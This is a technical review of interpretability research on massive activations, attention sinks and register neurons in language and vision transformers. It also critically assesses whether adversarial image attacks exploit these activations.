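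In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) tested the role of isolation by inserting the special beginning-of-text token at different places in a sentence that starts with "Summer". The results support that role in some models and show its limits in others. In Llama 2 7B, "Summer" had massive activations when it came first and lost them when the special token came before it, as the isolation account predicts. The first full stop kept its massive activations.

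In Llama 3 8B, however, the special token had massive activations even in the middle of the sentence, where it could attend to other words. Mistral 7B had none at the first token, "Summer", contrary to Mingjie Sun's earlier report that the first token has them. Its massive activations were at the first full stop, and moved to the special token when that was placed at the front. Isolation therefore can't be the only cause, and a token may not need it if its own vector is distinctive enough.

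After the step-up block, the direction of an affected token's hidden state carries little information about which token it is. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of the affected tokens differ before that block but point in almost the same direction after it. This is probably why clamping massive activations to their averages did no harm.

### The weights responsible

Oh and colleagues had found the responsible weights two years earlier, without the algebra. They followed the beginning-of-text token through the early layers of Llama 3 8B and saw that the extreme values first appear in the neurons of layer 2's feed-forward block, before D maps them back into the hidden state. They call the rows of G and U that feed the most active neurons "massive weights". The rows for the top five neurons contain 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model.

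Their test compares two changes to G and U in that one layer. The first sets the rows for the top five neurons to zero. The second zeroes every row except those, which removes thousands of times more weights. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
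| Llama 3 70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron's rows was enough to bring accuracy almost back to normal. This supports the view that creating massive activations is most of what the feed-forward block contributes in this layer. Oh and colleagues concluded more broadly that pre-training focuses mainly on the massive weights, but their experiment left the other layers intact, so it can't show where learning is concentrated in the model as a whole.

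In Gemma 2, by contrast, zeroing the massive weights did almost nothing, and neither did deleting G and U from the layer altogether. This seems to conflict with Owen and colleagues' finding that zeroing the massive activations themselves seriously damaged Gemma 2 2B. A likely explanation is that Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the sum, which limits how much one block can add. Its large values grow over many layers instead of appearing in one, so damaging one layer leaves most of the growth intact.

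Fine-tuning can also reduce a pre-trained model's dependence on massive weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B while randomly switching off massive weights, often at first and then less and less. They then zeroed the weights of the top three neurons. With one common fine-tuning method, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with a fall from 76.1% to 40.3% without the random switching. With another method, the benefit was much smaller. After the weights were zeroed, the model scored 47.7% with random switching and 40.4% without it.

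*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the massive activation in the original Llama 7B to a single entry of D in an early layer, which it calls a super weight. The paper reports that setting this entry to zero destroys the model's ability to produce text, while removing 7,000 other outlying weights, some of them larger, lowers accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that size alone doesn't identify such a weight. Zeroing the published super weights raised perplexity sharply in all five models they tried, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo 7B. But zeroing the largest weights they picked in five other models, for which nobody had published coordinates, had no measurable effect. This fits the derivation above, in which a large entry of D matters only if its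 neuron responds strongly to some token.

### Is there a single responsible layer?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations start in one layer of each model, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3 4B, their main example, this is layer 7. In layers 1 to 6, normalisation before the feed-forward block treats the first token much like the others. At layer 7, the first token comes out of normalisation much larger than the rest, because its biggest entries fall on the dimensions with the largest learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

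To separate the two effects, Shi and colleagues removed each component from that layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still developed raised values in the middle layers, but these faded in deeper layers. They concluded that the feed-forward block generates and sustains massive activations and that normalisation sets their scale.

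This is compatible with the quadratic account. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold the learned scales into G and U, so a large scale on the right dimensions becomes a larger eigenvalue in their algebra. The two papers differ only in whether they count the scales as part of normalisation or part of the feed-forward block.

They also agree on the location in the Qwen models. Layer 7 of Qwen3 8B contains step-up block 14, and layer 4 of Qwen2.5 7B contains step-up block 8. But Qwen2.5 7B has a second step-up block in layer 5, so "a single layer" is a slight simplification. For Llama 3.1 8B, Shi and colleagues name layer 6, or layer 7 in the version trained to follow instructions, while Oh and colleagues found the massive weights of the closely related Llama 3 8B in layer 2. In Llama 3.1, the first token's norm keeps rising after the first jump, so which layer is identified may depend on how large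 a jump has to be to count.

### Is one input dimension enough?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, challenge one step in the derivation. They tested six models and found that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. For the first token, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after SiLU was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

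Mao and colleagues begin their own account with the input to the step-up block. In Llama 3.2 1B, they fed the model random sequences of five tokens and compared the first token with the others. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. They call this dimension the massive activation gating channel. Each of the six models has one, in a fixed position.

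If the value c in this dimension is large and positive, SiLU passes the neurons that have a positive gate weight for it and shuts off those with a negative one. With i as the gating channel and j running over the neurons that pass, the output approaches

F(x) ≈ c² · Σ_j G_ji U_ji D_j

where D_j is column j of D, the set of weights through which neuron j writes to the hidden state. The output is quadratic again, without the assumption that SiLU does nothing. Squaring is what separates the tokens: 8.8 is about nine times as large as 1, but its square is 77 times as large. In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 dominates the sum almost completely, and the largest entries in its column of D are in the dimensions that end up with massive activations.

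To test the idea, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors that contained a few large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1742. The random vectors carried no meaning, so the response must come from the block's weights.

The two accounts are closer than the objection suggests, because if s points almost entirely along one dimension, s · x is nearly equal to c and λ(s · x)² is nearly λc². The SiLU comparison is also stricter than necessary, because it covers all neurons, while the derivation only requires SiLU to pass the few that write the massive activations.

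A pure square gives the same output for x and −x, whereas a gate lets only one sign through. When Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's value in dimension 894 with a range of numbers, massive activations were present at +25 and gone at −25, which a pure square can't explain. The quadratic formula therefore holds only on one side of zero.

The same experiment weakens the claim that this one dimension controls everything. Mao and colleagues also measured the attention sink as the average share of attention the first token received in the next layer. This share was normally 89% and fell to 46% when they set the dimension's value to −7.5 or lower. But it stayed near 89% for any value above −2.5, including values around zero, which are normal for other tokens. Removing the spike in dimension 894 was therefore not enough to weaken the sink, and some other part of the first token's hidden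 state must have sustained it.

Where the accounts overlap, they agree down to the individual neuron. Apple's *The Super Weight* lists the coordinates of super weights in several open models, each consisting of the feature dimension to which the weight writes and the neuron from which it reads. They can be compared with the neurons that Oh and colleagues ranked highest:

| Model | Top two neurons (Oh and colleagues) | Super weight: dimension, neuron (Apple) |
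|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7890, 10411 | 2533, 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7678, 8811 | 4743, 7678 |
| Mistral 7B | 7310, 8572 | 2070, 7310 |

In all three models, the super weight belongs to the top neuron. Dimension 2533 in Llama 2 7B is also one of the two in which Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. Mao and colleagues, who started from the input side, found neurons 10411 and 7890 in the same model. In a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B, they found neurons 2427 and 198, the top two on Oh's list for Llama 3 8B. Several independent searches using different methods have found the same few neurons, so this part of the explanation is quite secure for language models of this type. None of these searches explains why a particular neuron or dimension takes on this role during training.

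### Register neurons in vision transformers

The derivation for Llama doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers. They have no isolated first token, because all patches can attend to one another, and most vision transformers use feed-forward blocks without a gate. But Jiang and colleagues found a similar arrangement when they traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a 12-layer model.

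Across 1,000 images, the high norms first appeared after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and attention began to concentrate on the same patches right afterwards. The few neurons responsible for the high norms were active at all the high-norm patches in an image and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons, after the register tokens that can take over the large values.

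To find register neurons automatically, they averaged each neuron's activity over the high-norm patches of many images and kept the most active ones from the layers up to the jump. To move a high norm, they took each register neuron's highest value in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero at all other patches. The high norm and the attention both moved to the chosen patch. This worked for any patch or group of patches, and in one example they arranged the high norms in the shape of a heart. They also used the method to mask misleading text in images.

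Two control experiments show that the choice of neurons matters. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons had little effect. It still failed when Jiang and colleagues gave the random neurons the high values copied from the register neurons, so strong activation alone is not enough. The difference is that register neurons have large output weights in a few fixed dimensions, such as 408 and 579. These weights resemble the large columns of D in language models.

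The large values can also be moved out of the image to an extra token that starts as all zeros. Jiang and colleagues call it a test-time register, because it does the job of a trained register token without any retraining. OpenCLIP kept its accuracy with this token but not when the register neurons were switched off, so it evidently needs the large values, though not in any particular patch.

DINOv2 ViT-L, from the family that Pulfer and colleagues attacked, works in much the same way. The high norms appear at layer 17 of 24, and fewer than 25 neurons are consistently very active at the most prominent high-norm patch. Jiang and colleagues redirected 45 neurons to a test-time register and compared the result with a DINOv2 model trained with registers:

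| Task | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct regions | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Finding objects without labels, success rate | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |

One extra token was enough. Spreading the values over five tokens instead of one barely changed what the last attention block passed to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985).

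Why register neurons respond to some patches and not others is less clear. High-norm patches tend to lie in uniform areas, and some neurons in earlier layers already respond at the same positions before the norms rise. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons and note that attention layers or positional encoding may also contribute. In language models, nearly any first token triggers the mechanism, but in vision transformers the trigger depends on the image, so someone who can change pixels may be able to influence it.

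## Why does training give rise to them, and can a model do without them?

A newly initialised transformer has no massive activations. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, using Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Something in training must therefore favour them. Robustness to attack is one proposed explanation. Others are that massive activations supply a constant that attention needs, keep tokens from blending together, compress the hidden states, or are a side effect of where transformers apply normalisation. Models trained with certain design changes do without them with no measurable loss in performance, although a model that already has them may depend on them.

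### A hidden bias for attention

In Llama 2 7B, attention changes as soon as massive activations appear. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards, many of the scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the scores for the two tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax turns this gap into most of the attention weight. To see what the weight does, they split the attention output for token k into two sums, where C is the set of tokens with massive activations:

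output_k = Σ_{i in C} p_ki v_i + Σ_{i not in C} p_ki v_i

Here p_ki is the weight that token k gives to token i, and v_i is the value vector of token i. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum over C was nearly identical for every token in the text and much the same for other texts. The attention block therefore adds roughly the same vector everywhere, as a bias term would.

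After normalisation, a token with massive activations consists almost entirely of those few entries, so its key and value hardly depend on which word it is. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens typically vary in only one or two dimensions. In heads with an attention sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly fixed key than to the other keys.

The constant may be close to zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high attention scores because the angle between its key and the queries is small. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a short value vector outputs very little, so the sink can let a head stay inactive when it has nothing to contribute. Mingjie Sun's split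 doesn't separate this case from a useful bias, because a vector near zero is also constant.

If attention needs a constant, supplying one directly should make massive activations unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each head one extra learned key k′ and value v′:

Attention = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V; v′]

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three versions of a small GPT-2: the standard model, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with extra keys and values in its attention layers. Every token can attend to these extra keys and values, which belong to no token in the text. All three models reached the same performance. The first two developed massive activations, while in the third the largest activations only grew gradually from layer to layer.

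The result for the learned sink token suggests that a spare token for the large values is not enough to prevent massive activations. The network still has to compute that token's key and value from its hidden state in every layer, and a massive activation is one way to keep them constant. The extra key-value pair needs no such computation. This may also explain why the largest DINOv2 model with register tokens still has massive activations, now in a register. The researchers tested explicit biases only in a small GPT-2, so it is unknown whether larger models would perform equally well with them.

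### Keeping tokens apart

Attention averages value vectors, and repeated averaging can make tokens alike. Suppose two tokens have values 0 and 1 and each attend equally to both, so each receives 0.5 from the attention block. If each instead puts 90% of its weight on a sink with value 0 and splits the remaining 10% equally between the two tokens, it receives 0.05, a tenth as much of the shared average.

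Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue from theory and experiments that language models learn attention sinks because sinks prevent over-mixing. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the idea to massive activations. According to this paper, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. This fits the effect of normalisation, which shrinks the sink token's own content to almost nothing, so the token can draw heavy attention without spreading that content.

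The paper also reports that, with massive activations entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could restore attention sinks. This is expected if massive activations mainly keep the sink token from passing anything on, because a token without a value vector has nothing to pass on.

Over-mixing may be a smaller danger than the argument implies. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) multiplies together the attention matrices of GPT-2's 12 layers, averaged over heads, and measures how far the result is from the limit in which every token carries only the first token's content. The distance was about 0.0005 with attention alone, and 0.41 when the residual connection had half the weight in each layer. Residual connections therefore do much to keep tokens distinct. But the calculation leaves out value vectors and feed-forward blocks,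 so it can't show how much sinks contribute in the full network.

### Compression of the hidden states

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) links massive activations to a loss of diversity in the hidden states of the middle layers. It divides a language model's work into three phases: broad mixing between tokens in the early layers, compressed computation with little mixing in the middle, and selective refinement at the end. These phases roughly match the rise, plateau and fall of massive activations.

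Simple arithmetic explains some of this compression. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 99 with hidden states of length 10 and one with a hidden state of length 2,000. That token accounts for 4,000,000 of the total squared length of 4,009,900, or 99.8%. The text will score as nearly one-dimensional on a diversity measure computed over all tokens, even if the other 99 hidden states are as varied as ever. A low score therefore doesn't show that ordinary tokens have lost information.

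Shi and colleagues think it does some harm for the first token to always point the same way, because this makes attention less responsive to the text. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, they masked some of the first token's dimensions before attention in the layers after the massive activations appear, choosing the dimensions with the largest learned normalisation scales. Masking 10% of dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%.

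Masking all of the first token's dimensions reduced Qwen3 4B's accuracy to 37.9%. When Shi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place, it reached 62.2%. The model can thus learn to do almost as well when later attention blocks receive nothing from the first token, much as BERT adapted to losing its outlier dimensions.

### A by-product of pre-norm design

Massive activations may serve only purposes that a model could achieve by other means. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that they result from the usual pre-norm design, in which blocks normalise their input but not their output. Large values can then build up in the running sum of block outputs and supply the constant that attention uses.

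To test this, they trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads whose average attention to the sink token exceeds a set threshold.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
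| Block outputs normalised too | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Block outputs, queries and keys normalised | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising block outputs, as in Gemma 2, limits how much one block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so one large entry can't shrink the others, and a massive activation no longer produces a constant vector. Both changes greatly reduce the largest activations but leave many attention sinks.

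The last row shows the opposite pattern, with most of the sinks disappearing and the largest activation growing tenfold when short contexts are left out of the training loss. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help some heads concentrate on nearby words, by giving those heads somewhere to put attention that would otherwise go to distant text.

Perplexity stays close to 10 throughout, so neither phenomenon seems necessary for good language modelling. However, models with similar perplexity can differ in other abilities, and some of the reduced activations still exceed 100, the lower limit in the usual definition of a massive activation. Activation size also does not rise with quality in the standard model, where doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens improved perplexity to 9.5 but halved the largest activation to 1,848.

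Matched models like these could also test the adversarial hypothesis without the confounds of comparing small and large versions of DINOv2.

### Do massive activations create attention sinks?

Shi and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are a consequence of massive activations and not an artefact of softmax. In Qwen3 4B, massive activations emerge in layer 7 and a strong sink appears in layer 8. When they use a mask to weaken the first token's dominant dimensions, the sink weakens too but does not disappear.

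But a sink already appears in layer 7, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the first token's hidden state already having a fixed direction at that point. If they are right, a fixed direction can attract attention before any activation becomes massive.

Li tested the causal link by intervening on three models. In each, Li overwrote the three feature dimensions with the largest activations after every block, setting them either to zero or to the layer's median. Li calls this clamping, but the effect is closer to zeroing, because the large values disappear. The table gives the average share of attention that went to the beginning-of-text token, and the loss on ordinary text:

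| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama 3 8B, the sink nearly vanished, and its attention spread to other tokens. Tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token barely changed. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sink remained, although the intervention badly damaged both models. Overwriting three random dimensions had almost no effect on any of the three models.

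Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, but removing them leaves both sinks in place. Appearing in an earlier layer is therefore not enough to show that massive activations cause the sink.

Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, and the models also encode token positions differently. Three models are too few to show which difference matters, particularly as Llama 3 8B is about 20 times larger than Pythia 410M and the test used only eight texts. The link can also hold in a model with LayerNorm. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms in OpenCLIP to another patch, attention moved there too, although their intervention affected more than three dimensions.

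The positions are easier to reconcile if we consider trained models separately from models still to be trained. A trained Llama model relies on massive activations to produce its sinks, so removing the activations removes the sinks. But a new model can form sinks in another way if its design suppresses massive activations during training.

### Could sinks create massive activations instead?

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), Chen and Yao propose that the influence runs from sinks to massive activations, through training. Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss L with respect to the value vector of token s:

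∂L/∂v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

Here a_ts is the attention weight from token t to token s, and g_t is the gradient arriving at token t's attention output. If 1,000 later tokens each have a weight of 0.5 on the first token, its value vector receives gradients with a total weight of 500, and their sum can be very large. Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and found a gradient spike at the first token that was much larger for values than for keys.

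RMSNorm can shrink this gradient. When a gradient passes backwards through the normalisation step, its size is at most

(largest learned scale / rms(x)) × incoming gradient

where rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of the token's hidden state. A hidden state 100 times larger lowers this limit a hundredfold. In the forward direction, normalisation removes the scale, so a large hidden state costs little. Massive activations may therefore grow because they keep the gradients at the sink token under control.

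To test this, Chen and Yao added a step they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C). With C = 1, a vector of length 10 keeps 99% of its length, while one of length 0.1 keeps 1%. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so the step strongly reduces the gradient that reaches them through the values. The sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's hidden states were clearly smaller. Validation loss was slightly lower than in the standard models.

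V-scale also shrinks the sink token's value vector in the forward pass. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, removing that vector lets sinks exist without massive activations. The mixing account would therefore predict much the same outcome, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

### How they grow during training

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 of 143,000 training steps and then falls. In the middle layers, it usually climbs more and more slowly until training ends. One formula fits both patterns:

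ratio = A e^(−λx) log(x) + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and the researchers fitted the five constants A, λ, K, γ and t₀ separately for each layer. The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average over 188 layers, but it is not derived from any theory. The final ratio also depends on model size. It reached 3,200 in the largest model but only 83 in the smallest, which is far too low to count as massive by the usual definition.

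The ratio of the largest activation to the median can keep rising after the largest activation has begun to shrink, if the median falls faster. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) observed this in a model with 51 million parameters that they trained for *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*.

The random seed determines which feature dimensions become large. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia 410M trained with different seeds and found no overlap in their top three dimensions: 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the main copy, the eventual top three were already the largest early in training, from about step 4,000 onwards.

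Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the large values became concentrated in fewer dimensions. The top three dimensions went from 55% to 99% of the sink token's squared length, mostly because the values in other dimensions shrank. The top three can also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, deleting one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while deleting all three lowered it by 0.08. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some dimensions stay large while others shrink.

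In the paper's experiments, weight decay slows the growth, although the subtitle describes the growth as driven by weight decay. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. For the weights that write into the large dimensions, the raw gradient's push towards growth is about a hundredth of this pull. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which strengthens gradients that are small but persistent. After this adjustment, the push exceeds the pull and the weights grow.

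McClendon and colleagues also resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept rising with weight decay switched off and fell with it on. Across runs with different settings, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. They ran these interventions only on very small models, but weight decay had a similar effect in Shangwen Sun's 7-billion-parameter models, where the largest activation was 12,275 without it and 3,818 with it.

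When McClendon and colleagues deleted the largest activation in their small model and resumed training, it grew back. If a defence removes massive activations once and then fine-tunes the model, they might therefore return.

### Designs that avoid them

Gated attention has the strongest results so far. It multiplies the output of attention by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current hidden state, so a head can switch off without a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises the original tests by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. With gating, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. At 128,000 tokens, a longer context than in training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared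 with 31.7 for the ungated one.

Whether a gate removes attention sinks depends on its design. When all heads shared one gate score, Qiu and colleagues still found 30.1% of attention on the first token, although the activations shrank. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a single gate per token. A learned gate that did not depend on the input left a sink ratio of about 42% and a largest activation of 1,922. This supports the view that sinks act as an off switch that depends on the text, since a gate that stays the same for every input can't replace them.

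The production language model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or massive activations, so it is unknown whether the model avoids them. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit of gating in their own models, but these had only about one million parameters.

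A simpler option is to change softmax so that its weights needn't sum to one. One version, sometimes called softmax-off-by-one, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight_i = e^(z_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(z_j))

If three tokens all score −50, each now gets a weight of almost zero instead of a third. The added 1 acts like an extra token whose key and value are both zero, and Shi's full mask turns the first token into roughly that. A learned sink term replaces the 1 with a number that each head learns, and Mingjie Sun's explicit biases also add a learned value vector. OpenAI built learned sink terms into its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Other variants replace softmax with functions that can return exactly zero, and Rizwan and colleagues cite one that removes the sink. These variants have much less documented use in large models than gating does.

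Some models already use modified normalisation, with mixed results. Gemma 2 normalises its block outputs but still has massive activations. The more effective variant in Shangwen Sun's table also normalises queries and keys. It comes from the OLMo family of open models, which includes OLMo 2 7B, the only model in Owen's tests without massive activations.

Changing the training algorithm is another way to avoid outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters that lacked the usual outliers. Park and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens with a replacement for Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW is based. However, according to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, most major language models still use the standard pre-norm design and so remain likely to develop massive activations.

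## Do attacks on images exploit massive activations?

Attacks can severely degrade an image model's performance whether or not it has massive activations, so massive activations can't be the general reason that attacks work. They might still make attacks more damaging in some large models, as Pulfer and colleagues suggested in *Robustness Tokens*, but their direct evidence comes from a single image.

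### The hypothesis

Pulfer and colleagues got the idea from the results of their defence, which adds a few learned tokens to a frozen DINOv2 model. The defence helped larger models most, raising accuracy under attack from almost zero to 31.9% in the smallest model and 63.1% in the largest. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had recently described massive activations in large models, so Pulfer and colleagues suspected that attacks take advantage of these values and that the defence restores them. They first "hypothesize" that attacks "might in part" take advantage of massive activations, but in the conclusion they "discover" that attacks do.

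The pattern fits this explanation only loosely. The biggest improvement between consecutive sizes is from ViT-S to ViT-B (31.9% to 50.0%), but DINOv2 develops high-norm tokens only in ViT-L and larger models. The two largest models differ by only 0.2 points. In segmentation the pattern is absent, and the smallest model gained slightly more than the largest.

### What the attack does to the largest activations

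The attack needs no labels. If f(x) stands for the model's features for image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

cos(f(x), f(x′)) + ‖x − x′‖²

The first term turns the features away from the original ones, and the second keeps the change to the pixels small. (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward larger changes, contrary to the stated aim.) In the four standard DINOv2 models, 30 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced the average cosine similarity between original and attacked features to between 0.05 and 0.12, which makes them almost perpendicular.

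Pulfer and colleagues ran one image and its attacked copy through the ViT-L versions of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT-III. In each layer, they recorded the largest absolute activation among the class and patch tokens. The attack lowered this maximum sharply in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 but raised it slightly in DeiT-III, mostly in the last few layers. Pulfer and colleagues took the small difference in DeiT-III as a hint that the attack could not exploit massive activations as thoroughly in that model.

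The maximum was taken over all these tokens, so it would have stayed the same if the attack had only moved the large values to another patch. Its fall in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 therefore means that the values shrank.

This drop is worth taking seriously because zeroing massive activations ruined some language models and hurt CLIP. An attack that shrinks them might do similar harm. The attack might need only a small change to the image, because only a few register neurons drive the high norms and their response depends on the image. PGD follows the direction that changes the features fastest, so it could find such a weakness without the attacker knowing about it.

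An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that moving the large values could also do damage. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of a different object on it. This attack succeeded on 50.5% of about 1,000 photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, it succeeded on only 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%). A patch that receives a high norm evidently loses its content for the rest of the network. An attacker who could push high norms onto the main object might hide it in the same way, although this mechanism would differ from the shrinking that Pulfer and colleagues observed.

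### Cause or side effect?

The attack changes the final features as much as it can, so many other activations must change too. The one-image comparison doesn't show whether massive activations changed more than ordinary ones did. It also lacks a comparison with harmless distortions. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks*, Pulfer and colleagues found that DINOv2 ViT-S classified 95.8% of images correctly after strong JPEG compression, compared with 96.3% before. If such compression shrinks the massive activations of a larger model without harming its accuracy, the drop under attack would be weak evidence that the attack exploits them.

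Attacks on images could plausibly exploit massive activations, because ordinary corruptions often created or moved these activations in the vision-language models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. These corruptions usually didn't change the models' answers.

The drop could be a side effect of the attack. Darcet and colleagues found that high norms mostly form on patches that resemble their neighbours. An attack adds a faint pattern that differs from patch to patch, which makes the patches less alike and may stop high norms from forming. An easy test would be to add random noise of the same strength instead. If this explanation is right, the noise should shrink the massive activations about as much but harm accuracy far less.

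Another problem for the hypothesis is that losing the large values seems to account for only part of the damage an attack can do. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 still classifies more than half of ImageNet images correctly with its register neurons silenced. The feature-space attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks* reduced a CLIP model's accuracy on a similar test set from 55.95% to 0.03%, though the models and test sets differ.

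### Models without massive activations

If attacks depended on massive activations, models without them should be more robust. The next table gives the DINOv2 models' results without the defence. The accuracies come from a PGD attack on ImageNet labels, and the similarities come from the attack on features.

| DINOv2 model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy with registers, attacked | Similarity of attacked to original features |
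|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.09 |
| ViT-B | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| ViT-L | 85.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| ViT-G | 85.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.12 |

ViT-S has no massive activations, yet it loses all its accuracy under attack. AutoAttack gives much the same result, leaving ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L with 0.5%, 0.9% and 1.8% accuracy. MAE also lacks massive activations, and in *Task-Agnostic Attacks* an MAE model kept only 6.2% accuracy on Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet, while DINOv2 kept 0.2%.

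Registers make little difference to accuracy under attack. In the largest DINOv2 model that has them, accuracy is still only 0.9%, even though one register holds the massive activations and an attacker might be expected to have more trouble disturbing them there than in an image patch.

These results show that an attack doesn't need massive activations to succeed. They can't rule out that massive activations make large models somewhat more vulnerable, because an attack that leaves every model near zero hides any such difference. A weaker attack, or one that is harder to complete, would be more informative. The results for image retrieval, in which a model searches a collection for pictures of the same building, are slightly more informative. On the easy version, the attacked ViT-G scored 7.4 out of 100, compared with 0.6 for ViT-S, 1.6 for ViT-B and 1.0 for ViT-L.

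Pulfer and colleagues also report that their feature-space attack generally does better against smaller models, which they attribute to those models having fewer feature dimensions. If massive activations were a serious extra weakness, we would expect the attack to do better against larger models, though larger models may have other advantages that hide the effect.

The OpenCLIP results slightly favour the hypothesis. The base model has higher norms than the huge one, and the attack also changed its features more, leaving an average similarity of −0.02, compared with 0.10 for the huge model. But the similarities varied by 0.05 to 0.07 between batches of images, so the gap may not mean much.

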